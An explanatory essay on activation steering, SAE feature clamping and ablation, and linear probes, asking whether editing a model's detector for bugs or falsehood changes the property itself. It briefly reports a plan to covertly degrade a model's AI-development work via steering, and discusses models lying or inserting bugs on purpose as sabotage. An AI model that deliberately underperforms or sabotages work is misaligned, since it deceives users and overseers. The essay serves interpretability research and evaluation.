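# Editing what a model recognizes versus changing the property it recognizes

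## Detector features and what it means to edit one

A language model generates text by computing long lists of numbers. Some patterns in those numbers track facts about what the model is reading or writing, such as whether a line of code contains a bug, a statement is false or a request is dangerous. Researchers can find these patterns, measure them and overwrite them while the model runs. The practical hope is that if a model has an internal signal for bugs, adjusting it might lead the model to write fewer bugs.

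Whether an adjustment to the model works depends on which of three things it changes: the property, the model's recognition of it, or the response. The *property* is a fact that an outside check can settle, such as whether a program passes its tests. The *recognition* is an internal state that represents the property as present, rightly or wrongly. The *response* is whatever the model goes on to write. Taking the battery out of a smoke alarm stops the noise but doesn't affect the fire. A language model differs from the alarm because it also writes the code, so its internal signals may influence whether the program passes its tests.

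Companies have started to consider such edits for their products. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed steering vectors (a kind of edit explained below) among the methods it would use to quietly make its model Fable 5 less effective at some work on AI development. Willison (2026), who covered the announcement, reports that Anthropic backed away from the policy after an outcry from researchers.

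### The code error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

The clearest example of the problem comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024), which broke down the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model, into millions of components called features. One of them responded to errors in code. When the model was shown a short Python session in which a function `add(left, right)` returns `left + rihgt`, the feature fired almost continuously once the misspelled variable appeared. It fired on the same misspelling in C and Scheme, but not when "rihgt" appeared in walking directions written in English, so it doesn't detect misspellings in general. It also fired on division by zero and on a call that asked a function to repeat a word -1 times. In a large body of ordinary text, it was active on array overflows, attempts to add a string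 to a number, writes to a null pointer and the assertion that 1 equals 2.

Almost everything on that list ends in a crash or an error message. The list does not include programs that run without crashing or reporting an error but return the wrong number. Templeton and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they had not shown that the feature covers all errors in code, and that they suspected there are many features for different kinds of error.

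This shows only that the feature responds to bugs. To test whether it also influences what the model writes, the team set the feature to values they chose.

Researchers began with a correct version of the program and held the feature at three times the highest value it had reached in their data. In Python, `add(1, 2)` would return 3, but the model produced an error report ending with the false statement that Python cannot add two integers. The edit made the model treat the code as broken without changing the code itself.

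The next test used the misspelled version, with the feature set to minus five times its maximum. Without the edit, the model correctly predicted an error saying that no variable called `rihgt` exists. With the edit, it predicted 3, the output the program would have given if the variable had been spelled correctly. The code was again unchanged, so running it would still produce the error. The edit had made a correct prediction wrong, although someone who only counted error messages would have recorded an improvement.

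Then the team added one more `>>>`, which Python displays when it is ready for another line of code, to the end of the prompt and kept the feature forced down. The model now rewrote the function below the faulty version, with `right` spelled correctly. Templeton and colleagues call this result "somewhat delicate" because it is sensitive to the details of the prompt, but they take it as a sign of a deep connection between the feature and the model's understanding of bugs. They may be right, but the result comes from a single prompt, and the unedited model had already caught the bug in it.

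The last two outcomes differ because the model was doing different tasks. When it predicts the output of a finished program, an edit can make the prediction better or worse but can't change the program. When it writes code, its response is the code, so an edit that changes the response can also change the property. In the same study, Templeton and colleagues found another feature that fires on security vulnerabilities and held it at five times its maximum while the model wrote a small C program. The edited model allocated one byte too few for a string and never freed the memory, whereas the unedited model did both correctly. The edit introduced a real bug, but the opposite edit wouldn't necessarily remove bugs, because repairing a program requires knowing where its faults are and damaging one doesn't.

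### Activations, directions and probes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token it keeps a list of typically thousands of numbers, called activations. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. Interpretability researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. At a given layer and token it is a vector $x$ with $D$ entries. Templeton and colleagues studied the residual stream halfway up the stack, where they expected to find abstract concepts.

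A *direction* is a vector in the same space. The working assumption of most of this research is that a concept corresponds to a direction, so that one can measure how strongly the concept is present by taking the inner product of the activations with a vector $v$ of length 1:

$$v \cdot x = v_1x_1 + v_2x_2 + \dots + v_Dx_D$$

The easiest way to get a direction for bugs is to average the model's activations on buggy code and subtract its average activations on clean code.

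A *probe* is a small classifier that learns from labeled examples to predict a property from the activations. The usual kind is linear:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, and the function $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. The probe is separate from the model and reads its activations without affecting its output.

Both methods require someone to decide in advance what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, does not. It is a small separate network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few active parts out of a very large stock. For each feature $i$ the SAE computes an activity, which can never fall below zero, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from the activities:

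$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + b_i) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training penalizes the distance between $x$ and the rebuilt $\hat{x}$, as well as the total feature activity. The activity penalty pushes most features to zero on most tokens. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, and the code error feature comes from the smallest. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. After training, people or other models label each feature by looking at what activates it.

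Each SAE feature has two vectors, $e_i$ for reading the activations and $d_i$ for writing them back. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the reading half as detective and the writing half as generative, and they treat an SAE as a set of unlabeled linear probes. Editing an SAE feature adds or removes $d_i$, which can differ from $e_i$, the vector used for detection. From here on, *detector* means any probe, direction or SAE feature whose activity tracks a property.

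### Steering, clamping and ablation

*Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, with a strength $\alpha$ that the experimenter picks:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

*Clamping* sets an SAE feature to a fixed value $c$. Templeton and colleagues split the activations into the SAE's reconstruction and the remainder that it fails to capture, changed the one feature inside the reconstruction, and put the remainder back untouched. Everything else cancels, which leaves

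$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

They did this at every token. The code error experiments correspond to $c$ at 3 times and at minus 5 times the feature's maximum.

*Ablation* removes a contribution. For an SAE feature it is clamping with $c = 0$. For a plain direction of length 1, one subtracts whatever part of $x$ lies along it:

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\, d_i \qquad\text{or}\qquad x' = x - (v \cdot x)\, v$$

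A toy case with two numbers instead of thousands shows how these differ. Let $v = (0.6,\, 0.8)$, and suppose for simplicity that the same vector is used for both reading and writing. The detector fires on the activations $(2, 1)$, which give a reading of 2, but not on $(4, -3)$, which give a reading of 0.

| Activations | Reading before | After steering by 3 | After clamping to 3 | After ablation |
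|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Steering shifts both readings but keeps the gap between them. Clamping and ablation close the gap, so under either edit the detector no longer carries any information about which line has the bug. Ablation leaves the activations $(4, -3)$ unchanged because they have no component along $v$. Much of the argument about the reach of these edits starts from this fact.

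An SAE feature's activity is never negative in the unedited model, so the negative clamp, at minus five times the feature's maximum, creates a state that never occurs without editing. Failing to notice the bug corresponds more naturally to a value of zero. Templeton and colleagues report that they usually had to clamp features outside their observed range to get interesting results, possibly because related features normally fire together and they were changing only one. At around 100 times the maximum in either direction, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

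The choice of direction also matters. In seven cases where clamping a feature had worked, the same team built another direction by subtracting averages over a handful of examples. In five of those cases, including the one for code errors, this direction failed to steer the model usefully. They note that the simpler method might do as well or better with more examples. SAEs are also not generally the best way to steer a model. Jørgensen and Hansen used labeled data to choose SAE features and got much better steering than earlier tests had, but they found that asking the model in the prompt still worked better.

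### Recognition and response

Saying that a model recognizes a bug means more than that some number goes up when bugs appear. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can in principle be wrong. An incorrect representation leads later layers to process the input as though it had a property that it lacks. In Harding's example, a model mistakes "waltzes" in "John danced waltzes across the room" for a verb and therefore judges the sentence ungrammatical.

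The condition about error makes it possible to edit recognition while leaving the property alone. Templeton and colleagues demonstrated this with a feature for addition. They showed the model a function that multiplies its two inputs, asked for the result on 1 and 2, and held the addition feature at five times its maximum. The model answered 3 instead of 2 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs, even though the prompt still contained the line with the multiplication sign.

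The invented error message is harder to interpret. Perhaps the edit made the later layers process the code as faulty, or perhaps it just made error messages more likely as text, without any judgment about the code. The message didn't describe any fault the program had, which fits both explanations. From the output alone, it is hard to tell whether the edit changed what the model recognized or only how it responded.

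Some features mostly track the input or mostly drive the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features of Google's Gemma 2 models on how well each matches the tokens that set it off and how strongly it pushes the model to write the tokens associated with it. Features rarely scored high on both. Turning up a feature that fired on the word "primary" did almost nothing at moderate strength, and at high strength it made the model write "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". Turning up a feature associated with the word "hair", which had no such link to its input, produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Features that track the input were mostly in early layers, and those that drive the output were mostly in later ones. These tests concern single words rather than anything as abstract as a bug, so the split may be less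 clean for the code error feature, which comes from a middle layer and clearly does influence the output. Still, Arad and colleagues found that people usually choose features for steering by looking at what sets them off, and that discarding those with little effect on the output improved steering two- to threefold.

### Encoded, used and reported knowledge

A model's knowledge has three levels. Information is *encoded* if a probe can read it from the activations, *used* if it influences what the model does, and *reported* if the model states it. *Latent knowledge* is information that is encoded but not reported.

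A network can encode information that it doesn't use. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$ and computes three internal values: $i + j$, $i + j + k$, and $k$. Its output copies the second value and ignores the other two. A probe can read $i + j$ perfectly from the first value, but overwriting that value with anything else would not change the output.

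Something similar happens in real models. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. They trained probes for grammatical properties, then removed each property by ablating one direction after another until no linear probe could find it. A probe could tell where a phrase begins with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer. Removing that information barely changed word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing fine-grained parts of speech, such as whether a word is a plural noun, cut it from 94.1% to 12.3%. Only part of this drop comes from the number of directions removed, since removing the same number of random directions cut accuracy to 56.5%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had no detectable relation to how much the model depended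 on the information.

A model can also use information that doesn't appear in its answer. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence to complete with the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and it answered "Sacramento". A feature for California was among the five whose ablation hurt that answer most, but it ranked only 97th by strength of activity. The team call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows that choosing which feature to edit by how strongly it activates can miss features that matter to the answer.

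In the misspelled Python program, the bug was encoded, used and reported: the feature fired, forcing it down changed the output, and the unedited model correctly predicted the error. This is a *noticed* case, in which the property is present and the detector fires. In an *unnoticed* case, the property is present but the detector doesn't fire. The bugs a programmer most wants to remove are often unnoticed, because a model that had noticed them might not have written them. Templeton and colleagues didn't test any unnoticed cases and had no reliable way to measure how often a feature fires when it should. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), steering fixed 4.04% of errors but corrupted 14.66% of previously correct code, which gives some reason for caution even about the average case. This leaves the question of whether editing a detector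 can help with unnoticed cases as well as noticed ones.

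## Working out which cases an edit can reach

We can partly work out which cases an edit can reach from the formulas for the edits, without running experiments. This section derives two limits from those formulas. The derivations are original reasoning rather than published results, but several recent experiments test how well the limits describe real models.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs and 400 fail their tests. While the model writes, a bug detector fires on 240 of the 400 buggy programs and 60 of the 600 correct ones. That makes 240 noticed bugs, 160 unnoticed bugs and 60 false alarms. The model then writes all 1,000 programs again with an edit switched on, using the same prompts and the same randomness in sampling each token.

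### Ablating a feature that is silent

Suppose the detector is an SAE feature and the edit is ablation, which subtracts the feature's contribution $f_i(x)\,d_i$ from the activations. When the feature doesn't fire, $f_i(x) = 0$, so the edit subtracts nothing and the model generates the same next token as before. If the feature never fires while the model writes a program, every token stays the same and any bug in the program remains.

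So ablation can only repair noticed bugs. Let $p$ be the share of cases that have the property, $r$ the share of those that the detector notices, and $c$ the share of noticed cases that the edit puts right. Then

$$\text{fall in the property's rate} \;\le\; p \times r \times c$$

In the example, $p = 0.4$ and $r = 0.6$. If the edit repairs half of the noticed bugs, the rate falls by $0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.12$, or 120 programs, which leaves 280 buggy ones. Repairing every noticed bug would still leave 160. The formula gives an upper limit on the reduction because ablation also changes the 60 correct programs on which the feature fired, and may break some of them. If it breaks 20 while repairing half of the noticed bugs, 300 programs are buggy after the edit.

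It is quite possible for $c$ to be zero. Ablation reduces the detector's reading to zero on all 1,000 programs, but all 400 bugs may remain. The edit can help only if the active feature was contributing to the bug. This could happen if a model trained to continue text detects that a file is full of errors and continues in the same style. But if the feature only detects a mistake the model has already written, removing the feature doesn't fix the mistake. If the model was using the feature to avoid further mistakes, removing it makes the code worse.

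A detector's accuracy is weak evidence about $c$. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) predicted whether ablating a single feature would raise or lower the probability of the answer, then ablated it. They did this in four models, on tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. Among ablations that had any effect, predictions from a linear probe got the direction right in 17–35% of cases, while predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activations, got it right in 91–97%.

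Part of that gap arose because the probe read only the last token of the prompt. Many of the features were inactive there but active earlier, so the probe predicted no change, but the ablation changed the answer. The reach formula therefore counts a case as unnoticed only if the feature is inactive on every token.

The choice of feature also matters. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes an SAE feature that fires on words beginning with "s" but not on "short", so ablating it can't affect how the model handles "short". The model still represents that word's first letter through a second, more specific feature. A bug that seems undetected could likewise activate a different feature, in which case ablating several features together would raise $r$.

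The limit is much weaker for a plain direction than for an SAE feature. The inner product $v \cdot x$ is almost never exactly zero, so ablating the direction changes the model's activations on nearly every program, including the 160 with unnoticed bugs. These changes can be large. For example, readings might average 5 on correct programs and 7 on buggy ones, with the detector's threshold at 6. Ablation would set all of them to zero, a large change even on programs where the detector never fired.

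Researchers use the word "ablation" for both operations, even in work on SAEs. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) subtracts only each feature's own contribution, whereas *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) removes the entire component along the feature's writing vector, which is usually nonzero even when the feature is inactive. The ceiling of $p \times r \times c$ holds strictly only for the first method.

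### Adding the same amount to every reading

Steering does reach unnoticed cases, because it adds $\alpha v$ to the activations whether or not the detector fires. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the new reading is

$$v \cdot (x + \alpha v) = v \cdot x + \alpha$$

Steering raises every reading by the same amount, so the programs keep the same ranking and the readings carry no new information about which ones have bugs. The detector's AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a random buggy program above a random correct one, can't change either, because it depends only on the order of the scores (*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 2026).

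The result also holds when the reading and steering vectors differ, as they often do. If a probe with weights $w$ reads the activations, steering adds the same constant, $\alpha\,(w \cdot v)$, to its score in every case, before the final conversion to a probability. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that the vectors differ because the best linear probe corrects for how activations vary within each class, while the difference between the two class averages does not.

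Suppose the later layers respond when the reading exceeds some threshold $t$. After steering, they respond when $v \cdot x + \alpha > t$, or equivalently when $v \cdot x > t - \alpha$. Steering upward is therefore equivalent to lowering the threshold. The later layers then respond to some bugs they previously missed, but also to any correct programs whose readings were just as high.

Say that the lower threshold catches 320 of the 400 bugs and flags 180 correct programs. Compared with the original setting, that is 80 more bugs and 120 more false alarms. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what a flag does. Suppose that each flag makes the model rewrite the program and that half of the rewrites of buggy programs succeed:

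| Threshold | Bugs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Bugs left if rewriting breaks no correct programs | Bugs left if it breaks 10% of those flagged | Bugs left if it breaks 50% of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 240 | 60 | 280 | 286 | 310 |
| Lower | 320 | 180 | 240 | 258 | 330 |

The lower threshold is better as long as rewriting breaks fewer than one in three of the correct programs it is applied to. That breakage rate doesn't depend on the detector, and an evaluation that uses only buggy programs can't measure it.

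There is a statistical version of the same argument. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models steering as a change in the prior probability that a model gives to a concept, and examples in the prompt as evidence about it. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log(\text{odds after seeing the input}) = \log(\text{prior odds}) + \log(\text{strength of the evidence})$$

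Steering changes the first term on the right by the same amount for every input. It can make a model more likely to conclude that code has a bug, but it can't add information about which programs are more likely to have one.

### Whether real models behave this way

The claim about the detector's readings is exact. The claim about what the model does is not, because it assumes that later layers only compare the reading with a threshold. To test it, researchers have borrowed signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well an observer tells two kinds of case apart from how readily the observer says yes. If $H$ is the share of positive cases flagged, $F$ the share of negative cases flagged, and $z$ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, then

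$$\text{sensitivity} = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad \text{criterion} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

A higher criterion means more reluctance to flag. In the invented example, lowering the threshold reduces the criterion from 0.51 to −0.16 and sensitivity from 1.53 to 1.37. Sensitivity would stay exactly constant if the readings for buggy and correct programs followed bell curves of equal width, so a small change in measured sensitivity doesn't refute the threshold account.

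Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, applied these measures to a model's decision to act. They wrote 1,880 questions about whether a tool suits a situation, such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. For each of five models, they derived a direction from the model's own yes and no answers, then used it to steer the model on a separate test of when to call a software tool. All five became more likely to call one. Mistral-Small-24B's call rate rose from 37% of examples to 55%, its criterion fell from 0.39 to −0.13, and its accuracy dropped by about 3 points. No model's accuracy changed by more than 4 points, and in four of them the extra correct calls came with extra calls that the model should not have made.

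That result is a little less impressive than it looks, because the team only considered steering strengths that kept sensitivity within 25% of its original value. Their second experiment is more convincing. They trained four models to imitate their own steered copies, which made the change permanent, and tested them on unseen questions. In all four, the criterion moved toward acting and sensitivity did not change significantly. On five outside benchmarks, the AUROC of the answer probabilities stayed within 0.02 of its original value.

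Training the same models on correct labels raised their accuracy on unseen questions of the same type by 17 to 24 points, compared with 1 to 5 points for the models that had imitated their steered copies. The gain was larger because the labels contained information that the steering vector lacked. The improved sensitivity didn't carry over to the outside benchmarks. Where a benchmark had a fixed answer word, Dong and colleagues could also match steering by adding a constant to that word's score, which simply shifts the threshold.

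A shifted threshold can still be useful. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) studied a model that grades earthquake damage from photographs. It flagged 10 of 37 unsafe buildings and none of the 28 others. Zhou derived a "fear" direction from emotional photographs that showed no damaged buildings and added it during the assessment. The model then flagged 28 of the 37 unsafe buildings, and the published sensitivity and criterion imply that it also flagged 10 of the other 28. Sensitivity, the model's ability to tell unsafe buildings from the others, fell from about 1.5 to 1.0, but most inspectors would accept ten unnecessary warnings to find eighteen more unsafe buildings. The test set is small and covers one model, but random directions of the same length and a "happiness" direction had no significant effect.

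Mathematical errors are a less favorable case. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studies models that write a minus sign where a plus belongs. The steering direction shifts both wrong answers and matched correct answers. It shifts the wrong ones further, but the same layers are involved in both, and when tested by steering, none of the directions studied separated a mistaken minus from a correct one. Pushing the model away from minus signs will therefore fix some errors and make some correct answers wrong.

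### Where the limits fail

The threshold argument treats everything after the edited layer as a fixed rule applied to one number. Real layers compute many things from the activations, and the effect of a small push on some output score $F$ is approximately

$$\Delta F \approx \alpha\; v \cdot \nabla F(x)$$

where $\nabla F(x)$ is the gradient of that score. The push $\alpha v$ is the same for every input, but the gradient isn't, so steering can change how a model produces its output rather than just how readily it responds. It might lead the model to attend to a different part of the prompt (experiments on code have found shifts of this kind), to work for longer, or to check its answer more cautiously. A model that checks its work can find a bug that no detector had flagged when it wrote the code. Nothing in the two limits rules that out.

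So far there is little evidence that steering produces this kind of benefit. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) steers models on 512 arithmetic problems using directions associated with correct reasoning. The steering changes how long the answers are and how often the model backtracks, but it improves results on some problems and worsens them on others. Steering at more points mostly increases the number that get worse. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests seven ways of choosing a direction for correctness, and none gives a consistent improvement. One direction, trained by trial and error on a reward, raised that reward during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks. With so few tasks, this last result is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the others.

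Because gradients differ between inputs, a vector can also push some inputs in the wrong direction. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They used 36 sets of two-choice questions about an AI assistant's behavior and personality. For each set, they computed a vector by averaging the difference in activations between answers that showed a behavior and answers that didn't, over 250 examples. They then added the vector to one layer of Llama 2 7B Chat and compared the model's scores for the two answers with and without it on 500 further questions.

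The vectors worked on average, but for about a third of the individual questions, steering made the intended answer less likely. The share ranged from 3% in the best set to 50% in the worst. Results were similar across seven wordings of the training prompts, even though some of the resulting vectors for the same behavior were almost unrelated in direction. The team counted any change in the scores, however small, so the model presumably kept the same answer on many of the questions where steering had the wrong effect. They tested only one model, from 2023, and only on multiple-choice questions.

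Braun and colleagues found that steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions and when the two kinds of activation were well separated relative to their spread. Braun (2026) expands on the study in a thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, and concludes that a single straight direction is too simple a description of many behaviors. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) finds no useful relationship between separation and steering quality across 50 behaviors, but it measures the absolute gap between the averages, not the gap relative to the spread, so the results may not conflict. Either way, consistent differences and clear separation in the training data are not enough reason to trust a vector.

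The limits also depend on the threshold that separates noticed cases from unnoticed ones. The person who builds a probe chooses its threshold, and there is no reason to expect the model to use the same one. In the example, 160 bugs and 540 correct programs fell below the original threshold. Lowering it picked up half of those bugs but only 22% of the correct programs, so readings below the original threshold carried information, which later layers may already use. SAEs can also hide such information. In the ones that Jørgensen and Hansen used, each feature has a learned cutoff, and any activity below it is set to zero. Ablating the feature then leaves the weak signal in the activations, where the rest of the model can still use it.

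If the signal is weak, an edit could multiply each reading by, say, 3 instead of adding a constant. This would keep the readings in the same order but widen the gaps between them. If unrelated activity in later layers had been drowning out the signal, the model's decisions could become more accurate. But amplifying the signal adds no information to it, so this edit would not help the model recognize a bug that leaves no trace in the activations.

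### Properties that depend on a belief

Lying is a *belief-dependent property*. It requires believing that the statement is false, so changing the model's belief can remove it directly. A program with a bug, by contrast, fails its tests whatever the model believes about it.

Suppose that a model makes 100 false statements and that its internal state represents 30 of them as false. Those 30 could be lies, and for simplicity we can assume they all are. The other 70 are honest mistakes. If an edit erases the model's belief that the 30 statements are false without changing the statements, the number of lies falls to zero, but there are still 100 false statements. Someone who bought a car because the model said it had never been in an accident is no better off for learning that the model no longer believed that statement was false.

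Similarly, if a model inserts a bug on purpose, erasing its recognition of the bug turns sabotage into an accident, but the program still fails the same tests. An edit can therefore fully change a property that depends on the model's beliefs without reducing the harm that made people care about that property.

A more useful edit would leave the model's belief in place and change the response to match it. If the model's beliefs are right in those 30 cases, the edit turns 30 false statements into true ones. The 70 honest mistakes remain, because the model has no correct belief in those cases. The ceiling of $p \times r \times c$ therefore applies again to false statements, with $r$ as the share of them that the model recognizes as false.

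### How to test an edit

The derivations suggest a test that is not hard to run. Label every case with an outside check, such as a test suite, and record the detector's readings on the unedited model. Fix the threshold at this point, before looking at any results, and for an SAE feature count a case as noticed if the feature fires on any token. This gives four groups, for which the two limits make different predictions:

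| Group | Programs in the example | Ablating an SAE feature | Steering that only shifts a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy, noticed | 240 | Fixes possible | Fixes possible |
| Buggy, unnoticed | 160 | No change | Some fixes |
| Correct, flagged | 60 | Damage possible | Damage possible |
| Correct, not flagged | 540 | No change | Some damage |

The next step is to apply the edit and count the fixes and the damage in each group, since an overall success rate would hide both of the following results. If ablating an SAE feature changes anything in the second or fourth row, there is probably a mistake in the code or in the split. If steering repairs many unnoticed bugs and leaves nearly all of the 540 correct programs that the detector did not flag unchanged, the threshold account is wrong for that model.

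Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so some of the 400 failing programs will pass on a second attempt without any edit. If 10% do, 40 programs will seem to have been fixed by the edit. Running the unedited model twice, on both the failing and the correct programs, shows how many results to expect to change by chance.

The choice of denominator can make damage look small. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) tests edits to models' decisions about using tools. One edit to Phi-3.5-mini made 52 correct decisions wrong, which is 20% of all 264 correct decisions but 56% of the 93 that the study counts as exposed to damage. The paper also checks whether wrong answers that change become right, since with more than two options an edit can replace one error with another. Similarly, a program that stops crashing but returns the wrong number hasn't been repaired.

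It also helps to know what else an edit changed. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) steers a model's decision to use a tool, and reports separately how many cases flip from using a tool to not using one, how many flip the other way, and how the amount of reasoning changes. If an edit repairs bugs and also doubles the length of the model's reasoning, the extra reasoning may explain the gain, and asking the model to think for longer would be an obvious comparison.

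The next step is to repeat the whole test with random directions. If these repair as many bugs as the chosen vector, the gain comes from disturbing the model and not from anything specific to bugs. Dong and colleagues extended their steering experiment to sixteen models. Eleven moved significantly toward acting, but only four passed the checks against random directions and directions for other behaviors.

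Comparing a vector with random directions is a weak test, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the vector. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) examined a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less likely to tell users what they want to hear. None of 320 random directions had as large an effect. The researchers then made a harder test by rebuilding the vector after swapping the positive and negative examples in randomly chosen pairs. Four of the 320 vectors built this way had larger effects than the original, and all four pointed in much the same direction as it did. Luo and colleagues also recommend matching control vectors by how much they disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text, because two vectors of equal length can disturb those predictions by very different amounts.

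A vector can outperform every random direction and still act on the wrong property. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from multiple-choice questions on whether behavior is taboo, normal or expected, with the answers always labeled A, B and C in that order. When they rearranged the labels, the vectors mostly kept favoring the old letters. In one arrangement, the push was 3.0 on their scale toward the old letter and −0.3 toward the intended meaning. Anyone testing only with the original labels would have concluded that the vector changed the model's judgment. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out more generally that steering can work through activations that are the same for every possible input, which can control the output without representing anything about the particular input.

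Finally, an edit can't be reliably scored with the detector that it edited. Steering raises the detector's reading by a known amount and ablation sets it to zero, so the new reading only confirms that the code ran. *Don't Ask* (2026) reports a case where the reading changed far more than the behavior, in a small Llama model that rated its own state on a numerical scale. Steering only the text before the rating question moved the probe's score by 9 to 16 times its normal spread, but the ratings barely changed, with one partial exception.

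## Checking whether a detector reads the truth or the model's belief

Researchers usually train truth detectors on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." This statement is true, the model's internal state represents it as true, and the model answers "true" when asked. A detector that scores well on such statements could be reading the truth, the model's belief, or the answer the model is about to give.

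Suppose a model labels 1,000 statements true or false and gets 900 right. A probe that only reads the model's verdict will match the truth on the same 900, so it will look like a truth detector with 90% accuracy even though it adds no information to the model's output. Only the other 100 statements can distinguish it from a probe that tracks the truth. Editing the activations this probe reads changes the model's verdict, and the new verdict is right only if the old one was wrong.

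### How to build a truthfulness direction

Researchers usually collect statements labeled true or false, run the model on each, and record its activations at the last token. They then compute the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, or train a linear probe, as one would for bugs. The best-known example is Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), Marks and Tegmark found directions that carried over to new topics and sentence structures, but they tested only factual statements and certain layers.

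Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels, since people may not be able to check every answer a model gives. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, takes a yes-no question and completes it both ways, giving one text $x^+$ that ends in "Yes" and another $x^-$ that ends in "No". It subtracts the average activations of each group so that a probe can't simply read off the final word. It then trains a probe $p$ to make this quantity small:

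$$\big[\,p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\,\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, because exactly one of the answers is true. The second pushes one of them toward zero, which rules out assigning 0.5 to everything.

Across ten datasets and five models, this probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias toward one option, scored 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels scored 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also began prompts with wrongly answered questions to make the models give more wrong answers. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the unsupervised probe's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was an early sign that activations might contain correct answers that a model doesn't give.

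Nothing in the formula is specific to truth, so any property that one answer in each pair has and the other lacks can bring the loss to zero. For instance, if the prompt includes somebody's opinion, agreement with that opinion is such a property. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues built settings in which unsupervised methods found some other prominent feature instead of knowledge. They expect future unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty, for example in distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it is simulating knows.

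### What Inference-Time Intervention changed

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, turned a truth detector into an edit. They worked with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Using 5,918 labeled pairs of questions and answers, they trained a separate probe on each attention head of LLaMA-7B (attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens). The best head's probe classified 83.3% of held-out pairs correctly. While the model wrote each token, the team added a vector to the output of the heads with the most accurate probes:

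$$\alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the head's truthful direction, $\sigma$ is the usual spread of its activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ is the strength. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, truthfulness rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

That is a large gain, but any correct facts in the steered answers must already have been available to the model. The edit couldn't have supplied them, because a steering vector is the same for every question. It can't contain what medieval scholars believed about the shape of the Earth, to take one of the paper's examples. TruthfulQA is also a favorable test for this kind of edit, because a model trained on internet text has probably read both the misconception and its correction.

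The edit can also raise the truthfulness score by making the model decline to answer, since "I have no comment" counts as truthful. Li and colleagues guard against this with a main score that multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, and they report that stronger steering makes the model more truthful but less helpful. The gains were smaller on three benchmarks with other kinds of questions.

Li and colleagues describe their method as closing a gap between "knowing" and "telling", citing a 40-point difference in accuracy between the probes and the model's answers. That difference probably overstates how much the model knew. The probes had learned from labels on the same benchmark, and they only had to classify answers that someone else had written. That task is easier than writing a correct answer, and random guessing gets about half right.

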